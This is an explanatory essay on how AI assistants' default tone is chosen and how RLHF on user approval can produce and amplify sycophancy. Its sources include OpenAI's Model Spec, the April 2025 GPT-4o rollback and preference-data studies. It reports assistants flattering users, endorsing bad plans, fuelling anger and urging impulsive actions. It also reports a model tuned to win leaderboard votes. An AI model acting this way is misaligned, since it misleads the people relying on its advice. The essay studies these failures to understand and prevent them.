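# Should majority preference set an AI assistant's default temperament?

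## What a default temperament is and how it gets chosen

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Its default temperament is the tone, warmth and readiness to agree that it shows when nobody has changed its settings. Two assistants with the same knowledge can differ a good deal in how they treat a person who is wrong, upset or proud of a piece of work. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) counts tone, personality and response length as parts of a model's behaviour, and calls that behaviour critical to the way people interact with AI.

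Developers choose a default partly by finding out which answers people like. But people often like answers that match their views, even when those views are mistaken.

### One business plan, three answers

Suppose a user is about to put £40,000 of savings into a coffee kiosk and asks what the assistant thinks. Rent will be £4,000 a month, and the user expects to sell 60 cups a day at £3.50, 26 days a month. The plan does not work on these figures, because rent would take 73% of the £5,460 in monthly sales and leave £1,460 for coffee, milk, electricity, tax and the owner's living expenses.

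An affirming assistant might answer, "What a brilliant idea! You've clearly done your homework, and a spot like that will sell itself. Go for it." A balanced one might write, "I can see why the spot appeals to you, and it helps that you put numbers down before signing anything. But it worries me that rent would take nearly three-quarters of your sales, so I'd hold off on the lease until you find a cheaper pitch or a reason to expect far more customers." A blunt one might write, "This won't work. Rent would take 73% of sales. Don't sign."

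Warmth is friendliness and care in how an answer is given, whatever its content. The balanced and blunt answers reach the same verdict and differ mainly in warmth, so a warm answer can disagree. Agreeableness is readiness to endorse what the user says or does, whether or not it deserves it. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant, and the affirming answer is a clear example. A cold answer can also be sycophantic. "The plan is sound. Proceed." has no warmth and misleads the user just as badly.

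Nobody can identify sycophancy from the text of an answer alone, because a judge also has to know whether the plan was any good, which is often what the user was asking. If the user had good reason to expect 200 cups a day, rent would take 22% of sales and much of the praise would be fair.

OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, a behaviour specification in which it publishes how its assistant should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks for frank, genuine friendliness and separately forbids flattery. In one example, a user wants an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The approved answer praises the unexpected detail, suggests adding a sensory image, and mentions that the poem departs from the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The rejected answer is about as friendly, and its praise is defensible. Its fault is that it doesn't mention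 the syllables. An answer can thus be sycophantic because of what it leaves out, which is harder to spot than gushing.

The same document also gives examples of the opposite error. OpenAI rejects an answer that tells a user grieving for their father that friends who seem tired of hearing about it probably are. It also rejects an answer that corrects someone for calling Massachusetts a state when it is formally a commonwealth. A developer cannot fix sycophancy just by making the assistant disagree more, because some disagreement is also unwarranted.

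### Why there has to be a default, and why most people will keep it

Every answer has a manner, even if it is a flat one. When someone asks for code and says nothing about style, for example, the assistant must either explain the code or just deliver it. OpenAI argues for setting defaults in advance because working out the right choice from general principles each time, though possible in theory, would be impractical and would make the assistant less predictable.

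A developer could instead ask each new user to choose a temperament, but users would have to choose before seeing how each one handles a mistake, and the assistant would still need a default tone for people who skipped the question. Automatic adaptation looks more promising. Writing as OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo reported in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that some users want very direct and neutral answers and others want empathy and conversation, but most want both from a single assistant that adapts its tone to the context. A rule for adapting is still a default, because someone has to decide that a question about health gets more empathy than a request for advertising copy, and how much correction should come with the empathy.

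Most people will probably keep the default temperament they are given, as they often do with other defaults. Many more employees join a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically than when they must sign up. To change an assistant's temperament, a user has to know that a setting exists, find it, and be dissatisfied enough to bother. When the default is sycophantic, the last condition is the least likely to be met, because the kiosk owner who receives the affirming answer never sees the balanced one and has no particular reason to look for it.

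There are no direct figures on tone, so the nearest evidence is about choice of model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users could pick from a menu that included "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then reported that the daily share of users on reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) took these numbers to show how few people had ever used the menu. That is plausible, although a new model also attracts curiosity, and choosing a model is different from choosing a tone.

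A second figure is weaker evidence for the same point. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the older model GPT-4o, it said 0.1% of users still chose that model each day. Only paying users could choose it, so we can infer little from the figure about what everyone else would have done. ChatGPT has also had controls for warmth and enthusiasm since December 2025, with "more", "less" and "default" positions, as described in Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Neither figure counts the people who have changed these settings.

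The conclusion that most users keep the default is therefore an inference, but ChatGPT has so many users that the default matters even if the inference is somewhat wrong. Simo put the number at more than 800 million. If one in ten of them changed the temperament, about 720 million would still have the one OpenAI picked.

### Who decides at present

An AI assistant's developer chooses its default temperament. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company also collects outside opinion. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.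 That edition of the Spec gave the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and also called for critical feedback when appropriate.

Businesses that build on a model can also influence its temperament. In the constitution that specifies Claude's behaviour, Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the end users of those products. OpenAI likewise lets outside developers override many of its defaults. A bank, for example, may have chosen the temperament of the chatbot its customers use.

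OpenAI's Model Spec makes the default of warmth easier to override than the default against sycophancy. It assigns each instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override a root rule. The instruction to be warm is a guideline, so context alone can shift it. The instruction not to be sycophantic is one level higher, and only an explicit request can set it aside. OpenAI explains that trust depends on defaults about truthfulness and objectivity, and that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from them visible. In the kiosk case, a user's excitement may make the answer livelier, but it should not make the verdict on the lease more favorable.

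ChatGPT's default tone changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a more conversational default personality on 22 January 2026, a more measured tone on 10 February, less "overly declarative phrasing" on 3 March, fewer teaser-style phrases on 16 March, and a more natural everyday style on 28 May. On 5 May, OpenAI also began giving all ChatGPT users a new default model with fewer gratuitous emoji. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported this change and remarked that even subtle changes of tone can trigger a backlash. OpenAI said that the 3 March change directly reflected user feedback, though the company decided which feedback to act on.

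A behaviour specification is also only a target, so one has to look at the training to know which temperament users will meet. OpenAI aims to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents, gives the example of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic although the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.

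### How training produces a temperament

Training begins with a pre-trained model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a text in almost any voice, fawning or rude, and has no settled manner.

Developers then train the model on example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model learns to imitate these responses, which first gives it a temperament. If the examples open every criticism with a compliment, the assistant will too.

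Next, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer collects many of these choices as preference data. They may come from paid raters or ordinary users, and raters may follow instructions. OpenAI intended the first Model Spec partly as guidance for raters. These choices are one kind of approval signal, meaning any record of users liking an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a rating or a return visit.

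Since people cannot compare every answer that the assistant will ever write, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A lead of three points gives about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction.

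In training, the developer works backward from people's choices, adjusting the scores until the formula predicts those choices as well as possible. If 60 people in 100 prefer the affirming answer about the kiosk to the balanced one, the best fit puts the affirming answer's score higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41 points. The formula doesn't account for why people chose an answer, so someone who picked the affirming answer for its friendly tone raises its score as much as someone who picked it for its false reassurance.

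The next step gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The assistant answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Optimisation pressure, written β, is how strongly this step pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers.

Developers combine several sources of reward. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. It notes that the relative weights of these shape the model's behaviour. Anthropic relies less on human choices at this stage. According to Fortune (2026), Claude critiques and revises its own answers during training against the principles in its constitution. People wrote those principles, so human judgement still influences training, but through written rules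 about what an answer should be rather than a count of which answers people liked.

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks on it, and experienced staff spend time talking to it. If the results look good, OpenAI gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares it with the existing one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. After release, the company can still change the model's manner without retraining by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies each conversation. It made the January 2026 personality change this way. Users also continue to rate responses after release, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

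Approval therefore helps train the model and then helps decide whether it is good enough to release. A test that measures mostly what users like is a poor check on the model, because the model has already learned to please them.

If 60 people in 100 prefer the affirming answer, as in the earlier example, the reward model scores it higher, RLHF makes such answers more common, and the trial users, who resemble the original hundred, approve of the result. The preferences were counted correctly, but the assistant now encourages people to sign bad leases. Should the most popular temperament be the default when choosing by popularity may reward the fault the developer is trying to correct? The figure of 60 is invented, and much of the answer depends on how often real users make that choice, and why.

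## What user approval rewards

How often people choose the more agreeable answer depends partly on how developers collect their choices. Developers use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and similar reactions, votes between two answers, paid annotators' choices, and product usage figures. The same person can reward an answer in one of these ways and penalise it in another.

### What each signal records

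A thumbs-up shows that one user liked one answer. It doesn't show whether the user would have liked a different answer more, and most answers get no reaction. Meta's chatbot lets users attach a heart to a message, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages received one. The hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye.

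Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which responses users would give a heart. The model gave high scores to emotional, empathetic language and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The researchers then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the version with a small weight received 9.7% more of them and the version with a larger weight received 28% more, a rise from about 1,000 to about 1,280 per million messages. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The tone became more positive and bubbly for everyone, including the great majority of users who never press the heart button. The version with the larger weight also began saying goodbye for no reason, because past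 messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to earn a heart.

Users usually react to advice before they know how it turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude for signs that an exchange could leave the user with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not fit the user's own values. Users gave a thumbs-up at an above-average rate to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this. The researchers also found about 50 cases in which users sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it at once. One said, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Severe cases are rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Because the researchers studied conversations one at a time, they could not tell how many users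 who gave a thumbs-up later changed their minds.

A side-by-side vote records which of two answers a person prefers, so it picks up preferences too mild to prompt a thumbs-up. It doesn't record whether either answer was good, and people can't vote for an answer they aren't shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with what 21 language models wrote. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, the set included one that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time on average, although many people in every country preferred such answers. Temperament could have the same problem. If both answers praise the coffee kiosk, a person who wants a balanced answer can't show that by voting.

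A developer can choose paid annotators, train them and check their work. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour. The annotators went through training and attention tests, and explained 44% of their choices in writing. HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, drew on 115 people. Annotators may judge more carefully than a passing user, but they have no personal stake in the answer, and their choices partly reflect the instructions they were given. Han and colleagues see the influence of instructions as a drawback, since people who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

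Usage figures cover all users, including those who never press a feedback button, but they don't show why people come back. At Meta, users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. Hearts are therefore a convenient predictor of return visits, but people can return to something that does them no good. A developer who counted return visits as successes would include the users described by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, who consulted Claude compulsively, over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, and kept coming back after saying that they meant to act on their own.

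### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval signals can all agree and still mislead, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained what happened in a short post soon afterwards and a longer one on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. This one combined several changes that it had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

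The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the staff who tried it by hand worried about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance. The company gave the favourable figures more weight than the unease of a few experienced people and released the model.

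According to The Decoder's summary of a later New York Times report, a candidate that OpenAI called "HH" won the trials because users returned more often, although the team responsible for tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on this point, but in both, staff had doubts and OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results.

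OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people and, by OpenAI's own description, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use, user feedback and internal signals. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

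In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That is plausible, but the company had changed several things at once, and neither post isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The trial is firmer evidence, because a sample of users approved of a temperament that OpenAI started to withdraw four days after it began the release. But user feedback also helped expose the fault, so a developer would be unwise to ignore it.

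OpenAI then changed how it reviews launches. Behaviour problems, including deception and personality issues, can now block a release even when A/B tests show that trial users like the new model. The company promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would explore "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's defaults.

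### How far preference data favour agreement

One failed update is a poor guide to how often people prefer agreement, but researchers have also studied the choices that developers train on. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same lead author as *Who's in Charge?*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's views, and used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, and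 truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because an answer that matches the user's views may be correct. A second experiment therefore used 266 misconceptions. Crowd-workers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. But these workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tested whether bystanders could see through a persuasive falsehood, not whether people like to hear that they are right.

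In the same experiment, the reward model used to train Claude 2 rated the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, it usually got the higher rating, and even on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer was rated higher only 45% of the time. The comparison with bare corrections was uneven because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Even so, a correction seems to lose much less approval when it includes reasons.

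Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, set out to separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. They sampled three datasets and kept the examples in which the user made a claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena. HH-RLHF's crowd-workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type their own requests, see answers from two models and vote for one.

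A language model graded every example. It labelled the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable or one of three other types, and rated each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The researchers took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. Community Alignment offers four answers at a time, so the researchers split each choice into three pairs.

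| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable answer | Chose the less agreeable answer | Gap | Answers equally agreeable | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and they are not evidence either way. If we leave them out, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The invented kiosk figure of 60 in 100 is close to two of the three averages, but those averages include many users who were right.

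On valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5% in HH-RLHF and +14.2% in Chatbot Arena. People were rewarding answers that confirmed something true, as a developer would want. When the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, the datasets diverged, with gaps of +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and -2.3% in Community Alignment.

One example the researchers used to check their grader illustrates the moral and interpersonal category. A tenant whose daughter fell ill because of mould plans to open several accounts to wreck the landlord's ratings. The sycophantic answer sympathises and quietly goes along with the plan. The better answer also sympathises, but distinguishes one honest, detailed review from a campaign of fake ones.

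Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the sign changes from one dataset to another because the three projects put people in different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter wrote the message, so if the message is mistaken, a good answer would usually correct the voter. An HH-RLHF worker plays the part of the user. A Community Alignment annotator has been trained, often judges answers to a request that the researchers supplied, and sometimes has to write down reasons. The same person might want support in their own quarrel but prefer a frank answer when the quarrel is someone else's.

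Some of the other results fit this explanation. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people with a real problem want backing when the stakes are high, while people imagining the problem become more careful. What users ask for also matters. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, with a gap of -3.5%.

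The datasets also differ in more than the judge's role. They contain different claims, and the answers in Community Alignment come mostly from a model told to express diverse values, so they may vary little in how far they agree with the user. Nationality doesn't give a simple explanation either, because the gap among Community Alignment's American annotators ranged from +12.1% on partially valid factual claims to -14.2% on contested claims about the self. A proper test would show the same pair of answers to the person who asked and to a bystander.

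The researchers also counted the answers that agreed with the user when they should have corrected them. On this stricter measure, the gap was only +2.3% in HH-RLHF, +2.0% in Chatbot Arena and +0.1% in Community Alignment. The gaps are small mainly because the two answers seldom differed in this way. When only one answer wrongly agreed, people chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures show a modest preference for the wrong answer, which training can amplify.

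Dislike of unfair criticism was stronger, at least in Chatbot Arena. When only one answer pushed back without good reason, voters chose it only about a quarter of the time. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of assistants that object when the user is right.

All of these figures depend on a language model's judgement. The model matched the human verdict on about 92% of 299 examples. Two other models regraded the data and found gaps in the same direction in all three datasets, but the graders often disagreed about individual answers. On the pairs that all three graded, the main grader counted 42% of answers as inappropriate agreement, while the most lenient counted 31%. The direction of the gaps is therefore more reliable than a difference of a point or two.

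These results weaken the claim that people simply vote for flattery. If they did, the preference for agreement should appear in every dataset and persist when the user is wrong. But it is close to zero in Community Alignment, and in HH-RLHF it is larger for valid factual claims than for mistaken moral ones. Chatbot Arena fits the claim best, which is a concern because its voters most resemble the people whose ratings and votes a developer collects after release.

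A reward model could also learn to favour flattery from sensible choices. If most users in a dataset are right, most of the agreement that people reward is deserved, but the reward model may learn the broader rule that agreement is rewarded. It would then favour the affirming answer to the kiosk owner as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers check how often the users in their data are right and rebalance the data before training. They also found that giving an assistant a profile of its user increases unwarranted agreement.

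### Leaderboards that correct for style

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking of models, which it calculates from its votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. In August 2024 its organisers tried to find out how much of a model's rank came from presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(q_A − q_B) + g·z]))

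Here q is each model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is how much that difference sways voters. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' token counts (tokens are words or pieces of words) divided by their total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, which reflects how much more noticeable 20 extra tokens are in a short answer. The calculation estimates q and g together, so a model that wins mainly by writing more ends up with a lower q.

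The organisers also corrected for headings, bold type and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With these corrections, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues warn that the correction may remove some real quality, since an answer to a reasoning problem may be longer because it shows the working.

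Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed that a developer could raise a model's ranking by tuning it for these votes. In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That version reached second place, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta released a different one to the public. The organisers responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder noted that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

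The organisers said, in a statement Willison also reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they changed their policy. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the public version ranked around 32nd when they added it. The two versions may have differed in more than manner, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to chattiness.

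The organisers later extended the correction to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) counted emoji and had a language model sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive, based only on how the chatbot expressed itself. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. After the correction, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

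These win rates are evidence that voters like enthusiasm, which is closer to warmth than to sycophancy. The percentages don't control for answer quality, though, and Arena notes that cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

Any such correction depends on someone deciding what counts as mere style, which Li and colleagues admit is partly a matter of interpretation. Removing the effect of enthusiasm makes sense if enthusiasm is only style, but if warmth helps people take in bad news, the correction discards a preference that a developer ought to respect. Neither correction measures whether an answer agreed with a user who was wrong, so a model that flattered people briefly and in a neutral tone would keep any advantage it gained from the flattery.

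## How a shared bias survives counting and grows in training

Collecting more votes removes random error but not a bias that most voters share. If most voters mildly prefer flattery, for example, extra votes make it more certain that flattery will win, and training can then turn that mild preference into a strong habit in the assistant.

### When more voters help and when they hurt

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. In his jury theorem, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

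If voters each independently have a 45% chance of picking the better of two answers, a majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time. A single voter would do far better than either group. If each voter's chance is 55% instead, the majorities are right about 84% and more than 99.9% of the time.

Independent errors nearly cancel in a large crowd because they fall on both sides. One voter misreads a line and wrongly picks the first answer, while another misreads a different line and wrongly picks the second. The five-point lean in the 45% case doesn't cancel, because every voter has it. With 101 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 45, give or take 5, so they sometimes reach the 51 they need by chance. With 1,001 voters, the expected number is about 450, give or take 16, and they almost never reach the required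 501. The shortfall grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

Voters can also make the same mistake on some questions and not on others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that a secret ballot doesn't make errors independent, because people who never meet may still rely on the same evidence and assumptions. Raters who compare two answers about a coffee kiosk all read the same confidently worded sentences, so if those sentences mislead one rater, they will probably mislead others.

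Dietrich and Spiekermann write that a very large group is only "as good as the facts" it has to go on. Suppose each voter is right 65% of the time on straightforward questions, which make up two-thirds of the total, and 35% of the time on misleading ones, which make up the rest. Each voter is then right 55% of the time overall, as in the hopeful version of Condorcet's example. But the majority of a large crowd gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 67% of the time with 101 voters and no more often with a million.

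They also argue that the two assumptions Condorcet's original theorem needs, independence and competence, are hard to justify together. One can make voters' errors independent on paper by holding fixed everything the voters share, such as the evidence and the wording of the question. But some of the situations fixed this way will be misleading, and in those the voters are more often wrong than right.

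Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar reasoning to the people who label training data. If long shifts of distressing work made raters favour soothing answers, averaging their ratings would not remove that preference, even if every rater judged independently, because the average itself would have moved. Correlation between raters would also make a large dataset equivalent to fewer independent judgements than its size suggests. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the bias, because raters who share it would agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured the effect.

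### Taste and fact in the same vote

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, and much of what makes up a default temperament has none. If 60% of people like an assistant that opens with a joke, they aren't mistaken. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that judgements of taste may express desires, which no fact makes correct. On such matters, a larger vote gives a better estimate of what people like.

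But a choice between two answers usually mixes taste with fact. The kiosk plan fails on its own figures, so an answer that calls it sound is wrong, whatever its tone. The theorem applies wherever an answer can be judged by a standard outside the vote, such as whether it corrects a false claim or gives praise that the work deserves, but it doesn't apply to how gently the assistant breaks the news.

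Majority error is harder to define for moral and personal advice. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements have correct answers, so calling a majority "wrong" about a quarrel with a landlord assumes a standard that some voters may reject.

When raters just pick the "better" answer, the developer can't tell which question they were answering. Dietrich and Spiekermann see the same ambiguity in presidential elections, where some people vote for whoever would best serve the public good and others for whoever would best satisfy the citizens' wishes. A developer could reduce the ambiguity by asking raters separately which answer is more accurate and which is more pleasant.

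### How training enlarges a lean

The reward model can also lose information about how people voted. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), developers commonly train it to predict the majority's choice and discard or play down items on which raters disagreed. A 60/40 split and a 95/5 split can then become identical training examples. The paper also warns that people often give an answer without holding an opinion. If half the raters choose at random and the other half favour the affirming answer by 70 to 30, the total is 60 to 40, the same as if everyone had a mild preference for that answer.

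Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens after that. They treat RLHF as a trade-off in which training raises the average score of the assistant's answers but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model, meaning the assistant as it was before this stage. The higher the optimisation pressure β, the less the penalty counts. The ideal solution to this trade-off is

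new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

where r is the answer's score and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives the kiosk owner the affirming answer and the balanced answer equally often. If the reward model keeps the 60/40 preference from the earlier example, it can score the balanced answer at 0 and the affirming one at ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At β = 1, the affirming answer has a weight of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the balanced one 0.5, so the trained model affirms 0.75/1.25 = 60% of the time. At β = 5, training multiplies the affirming answer's starting weight by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model affirms 88% of the time.

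The voters' preference for flattery did not increase between those two figures. If the starting model affirmed bad plans half the time, the trained assistant reproduces the voters' split at β = 1 and exaggerates it at higher β. Each unit of β multiplies the starting model's odds of an affirming answer by 1.5, so the outcome also depends on how often that model affirmed bad plans.

| Affirming answers before training | After training at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
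|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

The values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. The table therefore illustrates the mechanism and doesn't describe any particular product.

### What decides the direction

Real assistants can write countless answers to each request, some of which agree with the user and some of which don't. Shapira and colleagues consider requests in which the user holds a false view. They let A equal 1 if an answer endorses that view and 0 if it doesn't, and prove that

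change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance, calculated over the starting model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have above-average weight exp(β × r) and negative if they tend to have below-average weight. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when the covariance is positive. In the kiosk example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.125 and Z is 1.25. Dividing the covariance by Z gives a change of 0.10, which is the rise from 50% to 60%.

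If the starting model never endorses a particular falsehood, A is always 0 and training has nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues point out that this protects an assistant even if the reward model favours agreement. Amplification is largest when the starting model endorses the falsehood in some responses but not others.

When β is small, the covariance result reduces to a simpler test, the mean-gap condition. For a single request, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Over many requests, the change in sycophancy depends on the average covariance between agreement and score.

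The simpler test can fail when β is large, because strong pressure favours the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 3, so the average correction scores 0.3. From an even start, the assistant agrees 55% of the time at β = 0.5, a rise in the direction the mean gap predicts. At β = 2 it agrees only 15% of the time, because it strongly favours the corrections that score 3. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high scores could increase agreement even if corrections scored higher on average. A developer therefore needs to know the scores of the best answers on each side as well as the averages.

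### How the raters' bias reaches the scores

Optimisation enlarges a gap in the scores but doesn't create one. To find the source of the gap, Shapira and colleagues look at what they call mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false view and the other corrects it. Comparing two corrections can't show whether people favour agreement.

For each mixed pair, let P be the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer. The researchers' measure of bias is

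B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

A pair that splits 50/50 contributes 0, a 60/40 split contributes 0.41, and a 40/60 split contributes −0.41. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices exactly, and the developer has unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the mean gap in the scores equals B. In that case, if B is positive, light training will make the assistant more sycophantic on that request.

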